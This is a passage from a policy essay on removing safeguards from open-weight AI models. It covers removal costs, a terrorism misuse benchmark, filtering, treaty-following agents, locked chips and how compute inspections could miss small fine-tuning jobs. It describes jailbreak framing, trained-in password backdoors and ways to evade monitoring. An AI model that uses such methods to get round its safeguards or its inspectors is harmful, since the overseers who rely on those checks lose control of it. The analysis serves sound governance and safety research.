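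The difference is that Scher and Thiergart have in mind a prohibited training run, which is expensive before anyone interferes with it. The RAND report gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A hundredfold increase would raise these to $7.8 billion and nearly $20 billion. If the increase took the form of delay, as in Scher and Thiergart's example, a three-month run would take 25 years.

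Costs of that size do affect the formula. If an undetected violation is worth $1 billion and costs $7.8 billion, *p*\* is negative, so the government would lose money by cheating even if it had no chance of being caught. The same hundredfold increase that makes a secret training run pointless raises the cost of a $200 removal to only $20,000. A government compares its gain with the total cost, so the multiple by which the cost rose doesn't affect its decision.

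Scher and Thiergart also apply the standard to hardware, for example to chips that need a licence in their built-in software to work. A government might have to defeat this protection on thousands of chips to carry out a large secret training run, so each extra hour per chip could add thousands of hours of work. Fine-tuning would need only a few chips, and the government might already have enough that predate the licensing system.

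They also accept that weaker measures can help, especially in combination, but tamper resistance would add little even as one layer among several. If three defences each made removal ten times as expensive and their effects multiplied, the cost would rise from $200 to $200,000, which is still only a fifth of the budget of an OC3 operation. Adding tamper resistance to a good inspection system wouldn't do much either, since a $200,000 removal cost would lower the *p*\* of the government in the example by 0.004 percentage points.

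Even rules that made training a model take a hundred times more compute would need constant tightening. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the hundredfold increase would disappear in about four and a half years if the parties left the rules unchanged. The GPU time needed to remove safeguards has fallen much faster, by more than a hundredfold in two years on Volkov's figures.

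## The case that removal cost matters for spread to non-state groups

A private group that wants an AI model without safeguards usually has little money, few people who know how to train models, and no data centre. According to the second position, these shortages make removal cost a useful predictor of how many such groups could use an altered model.

Money is the weakest of the three constraints at present, since even an amateur can afford a $200 removal. Skill is harder to price, and hardware matters more as models grow. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would fill 5,600 gigabytes, or the memory of 70 H100 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, renting that many costs $210 an hour, so an amateur with $1,000 could run the model for less than five hours. Compressing the weights to a quarter of that size would cut the number of chips to 18, and the same $1,000 would last about 18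 hours. Both chip counts are on the low side, since a running model needs extra memory for the text it is processing. For the largest models, then, a small group may find it harder to pay for running an altered copy than for making one. Renting also creates a customer record, unlike running a model on a home computer.

However, a group could buy access to an altered model from someone hosting it in a country that tolerates this, and would then need neither its own chips nor technical skill.

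### What terrorists could get from current models

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to counter terrorists' use of the internet, published the pilot results of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026. The benchmark lists 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, and the pilot tested 26 of them on 27 models, 23 of which were open-weight. Each test was a single written question with no follow-up. The supposed user admitted wanting to cause harm, gave no reason, or claimed to be a researcher. The testers graded nearly 2,500 answers.

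Two of the models were open-weight models that third parties had altered and put online. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with all of them. Across the whole set, the models refused 57% of requests outright and answered another 15% after warning that the request was dangerous. About a third of all answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find. To judge this, the testers had an AI agent search the web for the same information.

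The pilot also found that many safeguards fail even when no one modifies the weights. When the supposed user claimed to be a researcher instead of admitting a harmful purpose, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Models refused about 80% of the requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and running autonomous operations. Removing the safeguards could make models much more helpful with explosives, but they already gave most of the help requested on the other topics.

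The pilot tested only two altered models, and it measured their answers, not what anyone managed to do with them. It probably understates what a persistent user could get, because real users can rephrase a question after a refusal. It also doesn't measure how hard removal is, since the testers downloaded both models already altered, as a terrorist could.

Tech Against Terrorism has separately recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people used AI as an operational assistant, together linked to more than 70 deaths. The count does not show whether the AI changed the outcome or whether any of the plotters used an altered model.

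Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, expect AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they do, partly because terrorists have tended to choose technology that is accessible, cheap, simple and easy to adapt. If that is right, the difficulty of removing a model's safeguards matters a great deal. Few terrorists would bother with a method that requires a machine-learning specialist and a rack of rented chips, but a ready-made model that runs on a private computer, with its safeguards already removed, is the kind of tool they have preferred.

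### What novices managed in a laboratory

Getting an answer from a model is only part of making a biological weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps with the practical part. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet.

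In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better in four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have helped considerably or hurt slightly.

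Only nine people completed the core series, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The models it tested are also more than a year old. And because it compared AI with the internet, it did not measure the effect of a model's safeguards.

Even so, it is the best evidence available on whether AI help turns into laboratory results, and it suggests that in 2025 a lack of practical skill held novices back more than a lack of information did. A novice using an altered model may therefore be less dangerous in biology than the model's exam scores imply. The same reasoning doesn't apply to cyberattacks, which need no laboratory work.

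### How soon open-weight models catch up

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. At that lag, a capability available in January only through a company's servers, with filters and account checks, could by May be in a file that anyone can download.

The lag may be longer for particular skills. When the British and American testing institutes gave Kimi K3 a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American systems.

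A short lag limits what any single developer can achieve with tamper resistance. Suppose a company made removal cost $1 million, and four months later a competitor published an equally capable model with no effective safeguards. A criminal group that couldn't afford to remove the first model's safeguards would only have to wait for the second model. Nobody would pay more to alter a model than it costs to obtain or train an equally good one without safeguards, so raising the removal cost above that level adds no protection. Developers in different countries would therefore have to protect their models at about the same time, which is one reason for their governments to discuss tamper resistance.

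### Putting removal effort into a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could estimate harm from the effort needed to get round its safeguards. A hypothetical company pays testers to defeat the safeguards on its AI assistant and records how much effort they need. It then uses that figure in a model of how many people would attempt a harmful act and how likely they are to succeed. The estimate of harm falls as the required effort rises, because some people give up.

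A much simpler version shows the logic. Let *N* be the number of groups that would like to use a model for an attack in a given year, *F*(*c*) the share of them able and willing to bear a removal cost of *c*, and *u* the amount by which an altered model raises each group's chance of success. The expected number of additional successful attacks is then

*N* × *F*(*c*) × *u*

Suppose there are 1,000 such groups and an altered model raises each one's yearly chance of a successful attack by 0.1 percentage points (both figures are invented). If removal costs $200 and all of them can afford it, the result is one additional attack a year on average. At $20,000, if only ten groups can afford it, the result is one additional attack a century. The hundredfold increase in cost cuts this risk by 99%, though the same increase barely moved the deterrence threshold for a government.

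That calculation assumes every group has to remove the safeguards itself. This is reasonable for the hosted assistant that Clymer and colleagues have in mind, because the company can close accounts and fix weaknesses as it discovers them. It is a poor assumption for open-weight models, because one group can remove the safeguards and publish the result.

If each of the ten groups has a 10% chance of publishing its altered model, the probability that at least one of them does so is

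1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

In that case all 1,000 groups can have it, provided they can run it. The expected number of users is about 655 instead of ten, and they would be expected to carry out about 0.65 additional attacks a year. With sharing, the hundredfold increase reduces the expected number of users by about a third instead of 99%.

Some people who publish altered models are hobbyists who dislike refusals and have no plans for an attack, and some of them have good equipment and more skill than most criminals. A high removal cost therefore prevents spread only if it exceeds what the most capable person willing to share the result would spend, which may be much more than a typical terrorist group could. Websites that host models could restore some of this protection by taking altered copies down, but they could not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

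### If $200 does not stop criminals either

An obvious objection to the second position is that a criminal gang can afford the $200 price of removal, just as a government can, so at today's prices removal cost seems to matter for neither.

This is correct for current models, for which *F*(*c*) in the formula is close to one. A model's large size may not make removal much harder, since *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) reports experiments with removing refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

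But a low removal cost still helps a developer decide whether to publish a model's weights, which can't be undone. If the refusals come off for $200, the developer should judge the model as though it had none and ask how much it could help the worst person likely to download it. Many models would help very little, and publishing them is fine. If the answer is worrying, the developer can keep the model on its own servers, or filter the dangerous material out of the training data and measure again.

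Because it is irreversible, today's removal cost is not quite the right number. Epoch AI has estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year, while the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 1.4 times. Together they would make the same result 4.2 times cheaper every year. For removal still to cost $10,000 after three years, it would have to cost

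$10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $740,000

on the day of release. With hardware improvements alone, the figure would be about $27,000. The estimates describe the cost of training models, and the cost of removing safeguards may fall at a different rate. Still, O'Brien and colleagues' heaviest attack on a filtered model needed at most about $100 of chip time, so the best measured defence would have to improve by a factor of somewhere between 270 and 7,400. Larger models might turn out to be more expensive to retrain on a missing subject, but they also tend to learn from fewer examples.

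The need for specialist skill may be the next barrier to weaken. Retraining a model is a software task, and AI companies are building agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, partly to automate such work. An agent that can set up a training run, read the error messages and try again could replace much of the specialist's labour. A hosted agent might refuse if it detected the purpose, but training a model to answer more questions closely resembles ordinary commercial fine-tuning. An agent running on a model whose safeguards had already been removed would not refuse.

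It is uncertain how far this has gone. Researchers could test it directly with a trial like Hong and colleagues', in which novices retrain a model with an agent's help instead of growing cells. Agents will probably make it easy to alter a model well before they make it easy to produce a pathogen, because producing a pathogen requires physical work in a laboratory. If so, removal cost will become a worse guide to how many groups can obtain an altered model, and practical obstacles will become more important in limiting harm.

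### What the United States and China have agreed

Non-state groups were on the agenda when the two governments began their current talks on AI. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, AsiaOne reported that they would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. American officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use Mythos, an Anthropic model that had exposed serious flaws in widely used software, to disrupt the financial system. Anthropic had not published Mythos's weights, so the immediate concern was who could get access to the model.

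*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as wanting to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Five days after the summit opened, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, a vaguer commitment than a protocol.

At their September summit in Washington, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House did not define an incident, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The US had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, warned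 that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Both governments confirmed the channel, but the summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

Such a channel could help one government warn the other that criminals were using an altered model, but it would not make such models harder to get.

The third summit, in Shenzhen in November, moved further from the subject of non-state groups. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent's main AI result was an understanding that AI should not start major military operations without human involvement. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) described the two leaders as far apart, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi calling for human control.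 China's foreign ministry also announced an action plan for the wider relationship but gave no details or timeline, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

The announced results of the three summits include no verification regime and no rule about publishing model weights. The understanding on military decisions resembles a 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that in 2024 neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's, so there was nothing to verify.

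They think the new talks should stay that modest, with experts exchanging methods of testing and protecting models, including open-weight ones, but not negotiating a binding treaty. They advise the US against pressing China to restrict its open-weight models, because China has built its AI strategy on them and would see the pressure as an attempt to hold back a competitor. Pressing China would also be awkward for the US, which praised open models for their "geostrategic value" in its own AI Action Plan of July 2025.

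This is a serious obstacle to any joint rule on releases, but the parallel action that MacCarthy and Schonander favour might achieve part of what a joint rule would. A criminal who downloads a Chinese model can attack Chinese banks as easily as American ones, so each government has its own reasons to find out what its companies' models can do without safeguards before the weights are public.

### How a treaty could reach private groups

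Governments can promise each other that they will control what private actors do on their territory. The best-known precedent is Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously in 2004. It binds every UN member because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose obligations on states that never negotiated them.

The resolution forbids states to support non-state actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against such attempts, and control related materials through measures such as accounting, physical protection and export controls. A committee of the Council collects states' reports on what they have done. The committee has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone. Each state has considerable freedom to decide which laws are "appropriate" and "effective".

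A similar duty for AI would apply to the release of weights. Each government would require developers on its territory to try to remove a model's safeguards on a fixed budget before publishing any model above an agreed level of capability. The budget could be $1 million, the most that Nevo and colleagues allow for a crime syndicate's operation. The developer would report what the removal cost and what the altered model could do, and would have to withhold the weights if the altered model gave substantial help with listed weapons or attacks. Governments could also require companies that host models or rent out chips to take down altered copies, for instance, and check who is running them. They would also need to make developers protect unpublished weights from theft, since a stolen model spreads in the same way as a published one.

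Compliance with such a duty would be much easier to check than a promise about private copies. Once the weights are public, the other government can download them and repeat the test itself, without sending an inspector. A failed test would show that the developer's report was wrong or that the first government had ignored it.

By then, though, the release could not be undone, so the agreement would need a waiting period for the other side to test the model before release. The British and American institutes came close to this with Kimi K3, publishing their assessment on July 23, 2026, four days before the weights became available. But they had tested the version on the developer's servers, and no agreement required Moonshot AI to delay the release because of what they found.

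An agreement between only two governments would also leave out developers elsewhere. Companies and institutes in France and the United Arab Emirates publish open-weight models, and a group looking for one without effective safeguards could get it from a country that had no rule. The Security Council closed a similar gap for weapons materials by binding every state at once. Doing so for model weights would require the United States and China to vote in favor or abstain, since either can veto a resolution.

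## The case that safeguards could be made to restrain governments

Removing safeguards costs a few hundred dollars, which is negligible to a government facing billions of dollars in sanctions, and no existing defence raises that cost enough to change the government's decision. The strongest argument that safeguards could still restrain such a government is that developers and treaty partners could make removal easy to detect, or prevent it.

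### When removal would be large enough to notice

In the earlier example, a 20% chance of detection was enough to deter a government with $1 billion to gain and $4 billion to lose. Suppose a new defence forced that government to run 2,000 high-end chips for three months to remove a model's safeguards. At $3 per chip-hour, the 4.3 million chip-hours would cost about $13 million, which would lower the chance of detection needed to deter it only slightly, from 20% to 19.7%. But Baker and colleagues think inspectors could eventually detect work on that scale, so the government's chance of being caught might rise from almost nothing to well over 20%.

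Removal cost could restrain a government in this way if

*C*ᵣ > *C*_d

where *C*ᵣ is the compute that removal takes and *C*_d is the smallest undeclared use of compute that inspectors would reliably notice. Below *C*_d, extra compute is just a small expense.

The table shows how far filtering training data, the best measured defence, falls short under two assumptions about *C*_d. The first is the 2,000 chips for three months, near the lower end of the scale that Baker and colleagues discuss. The second, which is much stricter, is that inspectors would notice anything larger than 16 chips running for a month. It comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI that would cover any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s.

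| Smallest noticeable use (*C*_d) | Chip-hours | Shortfall for the 6.9-billion-parameter filtered model | Shortfall for the hypothetical model with 49 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 chips for three months | 4.3 million | about 500,000 times | about 70,000 times |
| 16 chips for one month | 11,520 | about 1,300 times | about 190 times |

The shortfall is therefore about five or six orders of magnitude on the larger scale, and two or three on the stricter one. It is even wider for an unfiltered model, since Volkov needed less than an hour on one GPU. The draft treaty separately limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. That is more than 1,000 times the compute in the largest attack shown here, so a government could retrain a model on the scale of that attack without exceeding the limit.

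Memory might be a better threshold than compute for the very largest models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, while Kimi K3 would take up about 1,400 even when compressed to a quarter of its full size. A government running an altered K3 would therefore need a cluster large enough for the draft treaty to cover, unless it compressed the model further. However, a government with an AI industry already has many such clusters and would only have to hide a small job on one of them.

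The strongest reason for optimism is that the gap between the compute needed to remove safeguards and *C*_d could close as models grow. *C*_d depends on what inspectors can see, whereas the compute used to train the leading models keeps rising. O'Brien and colleagues' heaviest attack used about 0.055% of the compute in the filtered model's original training. If removal always took that share, it would take 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 380,000 chip-hours, for a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. This is only one order of magnitude below the larger *C*_d in the table.

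But there is little reason to expect the share to stay constant. The amount of text needed to teach a model a subject probably depends on the subject, not on how much unrelated text the model has already processed. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, so removal will probably take a shrinking share of the original training compute.

Scher and Thiergart note that most research on tamper resistance is aimed at attackers who use less than 1% of the original training compute. A state might use more than 100% if it could keep the work secret. They accept that 1% could still be a useful target where inspections rule out anything larger. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, 1% would be about 100 chips running for a month, well short of 2,000 chips running for three months. For a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, it would be 6.9 million chip-hours, which is more than 2,000 chips would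 provide in three months.

An experiment could therefore show that this argument is right. Researchers would have to add safeguards to models of several sizes and find that the compute needed to remove them rose in proportion to training compute, staying at about 1% of it or more. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) considers defences such as TAR promising, but still at an early stage and technically demanding. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, however, finds that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the full range of tampering methods.

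Even a good experimental result would cover only the attacks that somebody had tried. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define what a real guarantee would be. Let *τ*(*A*) be the number of training updates that attack *A* needs before the model's error on the dangerous material falls to a chosen level. A guarantee is a number *B* for which

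*B* ≤ *τ*(*A*) for every attack *A* in a specified family

The guarantee must hold even for the fastest attack in the family of attacks it covers. To restrain a government, that family would have to include everything the government's engineers might try, and someone would have to convert the number of updates into compute.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that a model can be quick to retrain even if it contains no information about the dangerous material. They construct a simple mathematical model that has no such information and yet recovers in a single update. Measuring how much of this information remains in a released model therefore cannot guarantee that retraining will be slow, because the speed also depends on how the weights respond to training.

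### Knowledge a government would have to supply

A government with plenty of money could still lack the data or the people to restore knowledge that a developer had filtered out of a model. It can rent chips in a day, but it may need years to assemble a group of weapons scientists.

Scher and Thiergart describe a treaty version of filtering, in which countries agree on a list of especially dangerous knowledge and keep that knowledge out of their models' training data. It would most affect a state that had downloaded another country's open-weight model, had no advanced AI developer of its own, and had never run a weapons programme in the subject. Such a state could start by retraining the model on published research, as O'Brien and colleagues did, but would struggle to obtain the details that weapons programmes keep secret. Its staff might also be unable to tell whether the retrained model's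 answers were correct.

A government with a weapons programme can more easily restore the knowledge that filtering removes. It can train the model on its own records or include the relevant document with each question, an approach that worked well with the filtered models. Its scientists can check the answers. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons programmes and advanced AI developers, so a model without nuclear secrets would hardly slow either of them. Filtering is therefore more useful for a treaty with many parties than for an agreement between the two leading AI powers.

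Even a treaty with many parties would run into difficulties. Scher and Thiergart expect filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data to be moderately easy but harder to verify, since inspectors might have to re-run parts of the training. They also warn that an advanced model could work out knowledge it was never taught. And governments would have to define the dangerous knowledge before excluding it, which risks spreading it.

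The experimental support for filtering has also weakened. Rosati and colleagues trained O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart on biology questions for 293 updates each. The unfiltered model reached 68.9% accuracy on the training questions, and the filtered one 58.5%. They then changed how the filtered model's weights were expressed and repeated the test. The change needed no extra training or data and did not by itself alter the model's answers, but the filtered model now reached 69.3%. A similar change made the unfiltered model slower to retrain than the original filtered one, although the unfiltered model had lost none of its knowledge.

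Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance, which goes somewhat further than their results. On questions held back from training, the changed filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%. With only three runs per model and a spread of several percentage points, it is hard to tell whether a real difference remains. The test was also much shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attack and used questions instead of scientific papers. But a government's engineers need only one fast method, so the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues measured now looks like an upper estimate.

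A more realistic trial would give a team a large filtered model to retrain and the money and engineers of a mid-sized government, but no specialists in the missing subject. The subject could be a harmless one that nobody on the team knew. If the team could use any method, including supplied documents, and still could not match an unfiltered model after a year, filtering would be a real obstacle for governments with similar resources and no specialists. The result would be weak evidence about governments that already had the specialists.

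### Models that refuse to break agreements

Governments may come to rely on AI agents for much of their research and engineering. If those agents refused to help break a treaty, a government that wanted to cheat would have to do that work without them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a government that wants AI systems to research ways around treaty limits on the connections between chips.

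Companies such as OpenAI already write a specification of how a model should behave and train the model to follow it. Under a proposal Scher and Thiergart call "model behavior specifications", governments would agree to include certain rules in these documents, such as abiding by international agreements about AI or not carrying out a military first strike. Inspectors would re-run portions of the training to confirm that the developer's record was genuine. They would then check the record for the agreed rules and for obvious hidden exceptions, and confirm that the deployed model came from that training run. Testing the finished model would not be enough, because current tests cannot establish what a model is inclined to do when nobody is testing it.

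In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) develop a more detailed version. Their agent follows its government's instructions but refuses any action that would violate a designated treaty. Suppose an official tells it to schedule a training run across five data centres, and the treaty limits the size of such runs. The agent first identifies the relevant provision and considers how to interpret it, for example whether five linked runs count as one. If the text is unclear, it may consult the rulings of a tribunal set up by the treaty. It then estimates the probability that the plan would breach the treaty, and proceeds only if this is within the level of legal risk the treaty allows.

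Maas and Olasunkanmi have good reasons for wanting such agents. An official who receives an illegal order may refuse it, leak it to the press or worry about prosecution, but an AI agent that is merely loyal would do none of these things. It might even break a treaty without being told to, because it judged that this would help its government. Other governments could not easily tell whether anyone had ordered the violation, so a government acting in good faith would have trouble proving that nobody had.

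It is less certain that the agents would apply the law correctly. In the 2025 Jessup international law moot court competition, anonymous AI-written submissions received average to superior scores, though the judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in the assumption that an agent can reflect on legal issues and decide to refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi themselves warn that an agent may favour interpretations that suit its government, and that its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

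The more serious problem is that the agent's owner can retrain it. Scher and Thiergart note that a government could fine-tune the rules away or train in a secret password that switches them off. They consider preventing this an unsolved problem, and a harder one than stopping users from persuading a hosted model to break its rules. Maas and Olasunkanmi also list verification among their open questions. They suggest checking that the weights match an approved version, or making agents connect regularly to a certified server that would compare samples of their legal judgments with an independent agent's. Neither check would cover an altered copy in a hidden data centre.

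A government also would not need its AI workforce to do the retraining, because a few human engineers could do a job this small. The altered agents could then help with the rest of the violation. Treaty-following agents would therefore be most useful to a government that intends to comply and wants to avoid accidental breaches.

A safeguard against breaching a treaty could restrain an unwilling government only if even a skilled team with full access to the weights could not make the agent plan a breach without ruining its general competence. This may be harder to achieve than for other safeguards because governments amend treaties, while a rule against making biological weapons can stay the same for decades. The agent would have to accept a genuine amendment and still resist retraining that imitated one.

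### Chips that run only approved work

If the owner can always retrain the model, another option is to restrict the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses fitting AI chips with a second, secure processor, called a guarantee processor. It checks what the AI chip is doing and can enforce rules about what the chip may do next. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both and disables the device if someone tries to open it.

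Scher and Thiergart suggest that such chips could run or train only models that an international authority had approved. For a verified snapshot, the authority might sign the hash of the accepted weights, and the guarantee processor would check the signature before loading them, so a fine-tuned copy would not load. The processor could also block the fine-tuning job. Baker and colleagues call such hardware "compliance-locked" and note that it both verifies and enforces a rule, because it prevents the violation.

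*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a looser arrangement against the removal of safeguards, which combines verified records of training runs with a cap on the compute available for work without such records. The cap would have to be under about nine chip-hours to block the heaviest attack on a filtered model, and under half an hour on one GPU to block Volkov's attack on Llama 3 70B. It would also have to apply to all of a government's chips together, or the government could divide the work among them. In practice, nearly everything that ran on an AI chip would need a verified record.

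A physical barrier has an advantage over a financial one, because a government can't get past it by paying for more chip time. But the government has the chips in its own buildings, along with laboratories and as much time as it wants. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that compromising even a few chips would allow violations involving fine-tuning, and that extracting a powerful model from the protected system might take only one compromised chip. Once the weights are out, the government can alter them on any older or unregistered chips it still has.

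Aarne and Petrie's own proposal for inspecting new chips shows why small violations are so difficult to prevent. Inspectors would take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and examine them in detail. If *s* is the share of devices sampled and *n* the number that someone has sabotaged, the probability of sampling at least one sabotaged device is

1 − (1 − *s*)*ⁿ*

With 1,000 sabotaged devices, the probability is 63%. With ten, it is only 1%, and ten is about as many H100s as it takes to fine-tune all the weights of a 65-billion-parameter model. Aarne and Petrie also propose distributing devices at random, so that a government that had sabotaged ten might never receive them. Random distribution would help against sabotage during manufacture, but not if the government waited for delivery and attacked ordinary devices in its own laboratory.

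The two sides would also have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two guarantee processors, one from each bloc of countries, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Each bloc could also build an enclosure, one inside the other. They expect software and processor designs to be fairly easy to check, but physical defences are a less established science and harder to verify. Baker and colleagues likewise think on-chip verification could probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress, and insecure chips already in use may need replacing.

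Governments may also resist the locks because a mechanism that can stop a forbidden workload might let a rival shut down chips doing legitimate work. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would reduce the danger of abuse, but a government would still have to accept foreign control over hardware that its economy and armed forces might depend on.

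Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that such restrictions might take two to six years to develop and would have to cover nearly all AI chips. They think controlling every device is probably infeasible if the model can run on consumer hardware. Locked chips also would not stop a government from running an open-weight model it has already downloaded if it has enough unlocked chips.

In a convincing test, expert teams from both sides would spend years attacking randomly selected devices in well-equipped laboratories. The locks would have to prevent them from extracting a model or running an unapproved job on even one device. The two governments would also need good evidence that neither had enough unlocked chips left to run the model. If both conditions were met, the price of fine-tuning would no longer matter, because neither government would have anywhere to do it.

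## Whether inspectors could detect a small modification by a government

If a government has ordinary chips and can easily afford to remove a model's safeguards, the remaining deterrent is the risk of getting caught. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of detection was enough to deter it. Inspectors would have to reach that chance of detecting a job that may take one chip half an hour.

### How compute accounting works

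Inspectors need something they can count. Baker and colleagues chose chip time because AI chips have few other uses and take up a lot of space, whereas a model's weights take up almost none. They cite a 2024 storage price of $90 for two terabytes. At that price, the three drives needed to hold all of Kimi K3's weights would cost $270.

They divide the inspectors' task into four subgoals. Suppose a government declares a data centre with 100,000 chips and says that it spent last month training one model there and answering users' questions with another. Inspectors then have to do four things:

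1. Check that the declared work really happened. They can re-run randomly chosen stretches of the training, starting from a saved copy of the half-trained model, and see whether they arrive at roughly the next saved copy.
2. Check that the declared work follows the rules, for example by running safety tests on the finished model.
3. Check that the declared data centre did nothing else. They compare the chip time that the declared jobs needed with the time the chips were running.
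4. Check that the government has no other large groups of chips, for instance by following a random sample of chips from the factory until someone destroys them.

A government that wants to cheat has to evade only one of these checks, so it will pick the weakest. If inspectors would catch 90% of secret jobs in declared data centres but only 2% of those on hidden chips, the government will use hidden chips and face a 2% risk of being caught.

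A government that wanted to remove a model's safeguards would do better to leave the job out of its declaration than to declare it as ordinary fine-tuning, because inspectors would test the model that came out of a declared job. It could run the undeclared job in spare time on declared chips, or on chips that the inspectors don't know about.

### How much a small error can hide

Baker and colleagues describe a scale of thousands of chips running for several months. The low end of that scale is roughly 2,000 chips running for 60 days, or 2.9 million chip-hours. Volkov's 2024 removal of safeguards used half a chip-hour, nearly six million times less.

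Baker and colleagues' warning about small violations applies even within a large project. They write that inspectors might be able to confirm that 90% of a large model's training data followed a rule, but not necessarily that all of it did. They add that inspection methods usually rely on random samples and approximations, which make a small violation hard to distinguish from statistical noise.

The noise comes partly from the way inspectors would estimate how much chip time a declared job needed. In one of the three methods that Baker and colleagues outline, the estimate is

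chip-hours accounted for = *O* / (*R* × *U*)

where *O* is the number of operations in the declared job, *R* is the most operations a chip could theoretically do in an hour, and *U* is the share of that maximum the job can achieve in practice. Inspectors can work out *O* from the declared model and data, but *U* varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the chips and the programming.

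Training commonly achieves about 50% of the chips' maximum computing speed. If inspectors assumed 50% and the government's engineers secretly achieved 55%, the declared work would finish early and leave 9% of the chip time free, or about 218,000 chip-hours a day at a 100,000-chip data centre. Inspectors could assume a higher figure, but then an honest government with less skilled engineers couldn't account for all its chip time. Comparing the chips' power use with the pattern expected for the declared job would help, since a more efficient method might draw power differently.

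Suppose inspectors eventually got the error down to 1%. Baker and colleagues give no percentage, so this figure is only an illustration. It is probably optimistic, since the output of Meta's chips varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day when it trained Llama 3. One hundred thousand chips provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so a 1% error is 24,000 chip-hours. Within that margin, a government could carry out 48,000 removals like Volkov's every day, at half a chip-hour each, or about 700 of the heaviest attacks on a filtered model, at 34 chip-hours each.

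To notice one half-hour removal of safeguards in a day's work at this data centre, inspectors would have to account for chip time to within one part in 4.8 million. Investigating every small discrepancy instead would mean investigating every large data centre every day, including those of governments that had done nothing wrong.

The same 1% margin could also hide the use of an altered model. It amounts to 1,000 chips running continuously, enough for about 55 compressed copies of Kimi K3 at 18 chips each. A team of weapons scientists would need far less. A government that wanted to give the altered model to its whole army or civil service might need many thousands of chips, which inspectors would be much more likely to notice.

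### Six ways to look for a violation

Measuring chip time from outside is only one option. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four subgoals on its own. The table's last column gives their view of whether each layer could also deal with an advanced model running on a small scale.

| Layer | What inspectors would rely on | Small-scale use |
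|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records that the chips sign for each job | Possible |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | Possible |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical measurements | Unlikely |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report a violation privately | Unlikely |
| Interviews | Staff who give a violation away by mistake | Unlikely |
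| National intelligence | Spying, including hacking and intercepted messages | Unlikely |

These judgments are about running a model, not fine-tuning it. But the sensors would also miss a small fine-tuning job, because it would fall within their margin of error.

Whistleblowers, interviews and spies all become less useful as fewer people know the secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of exposing it in a given year (an invented figure). With 287 people, the chance that at least one does so is

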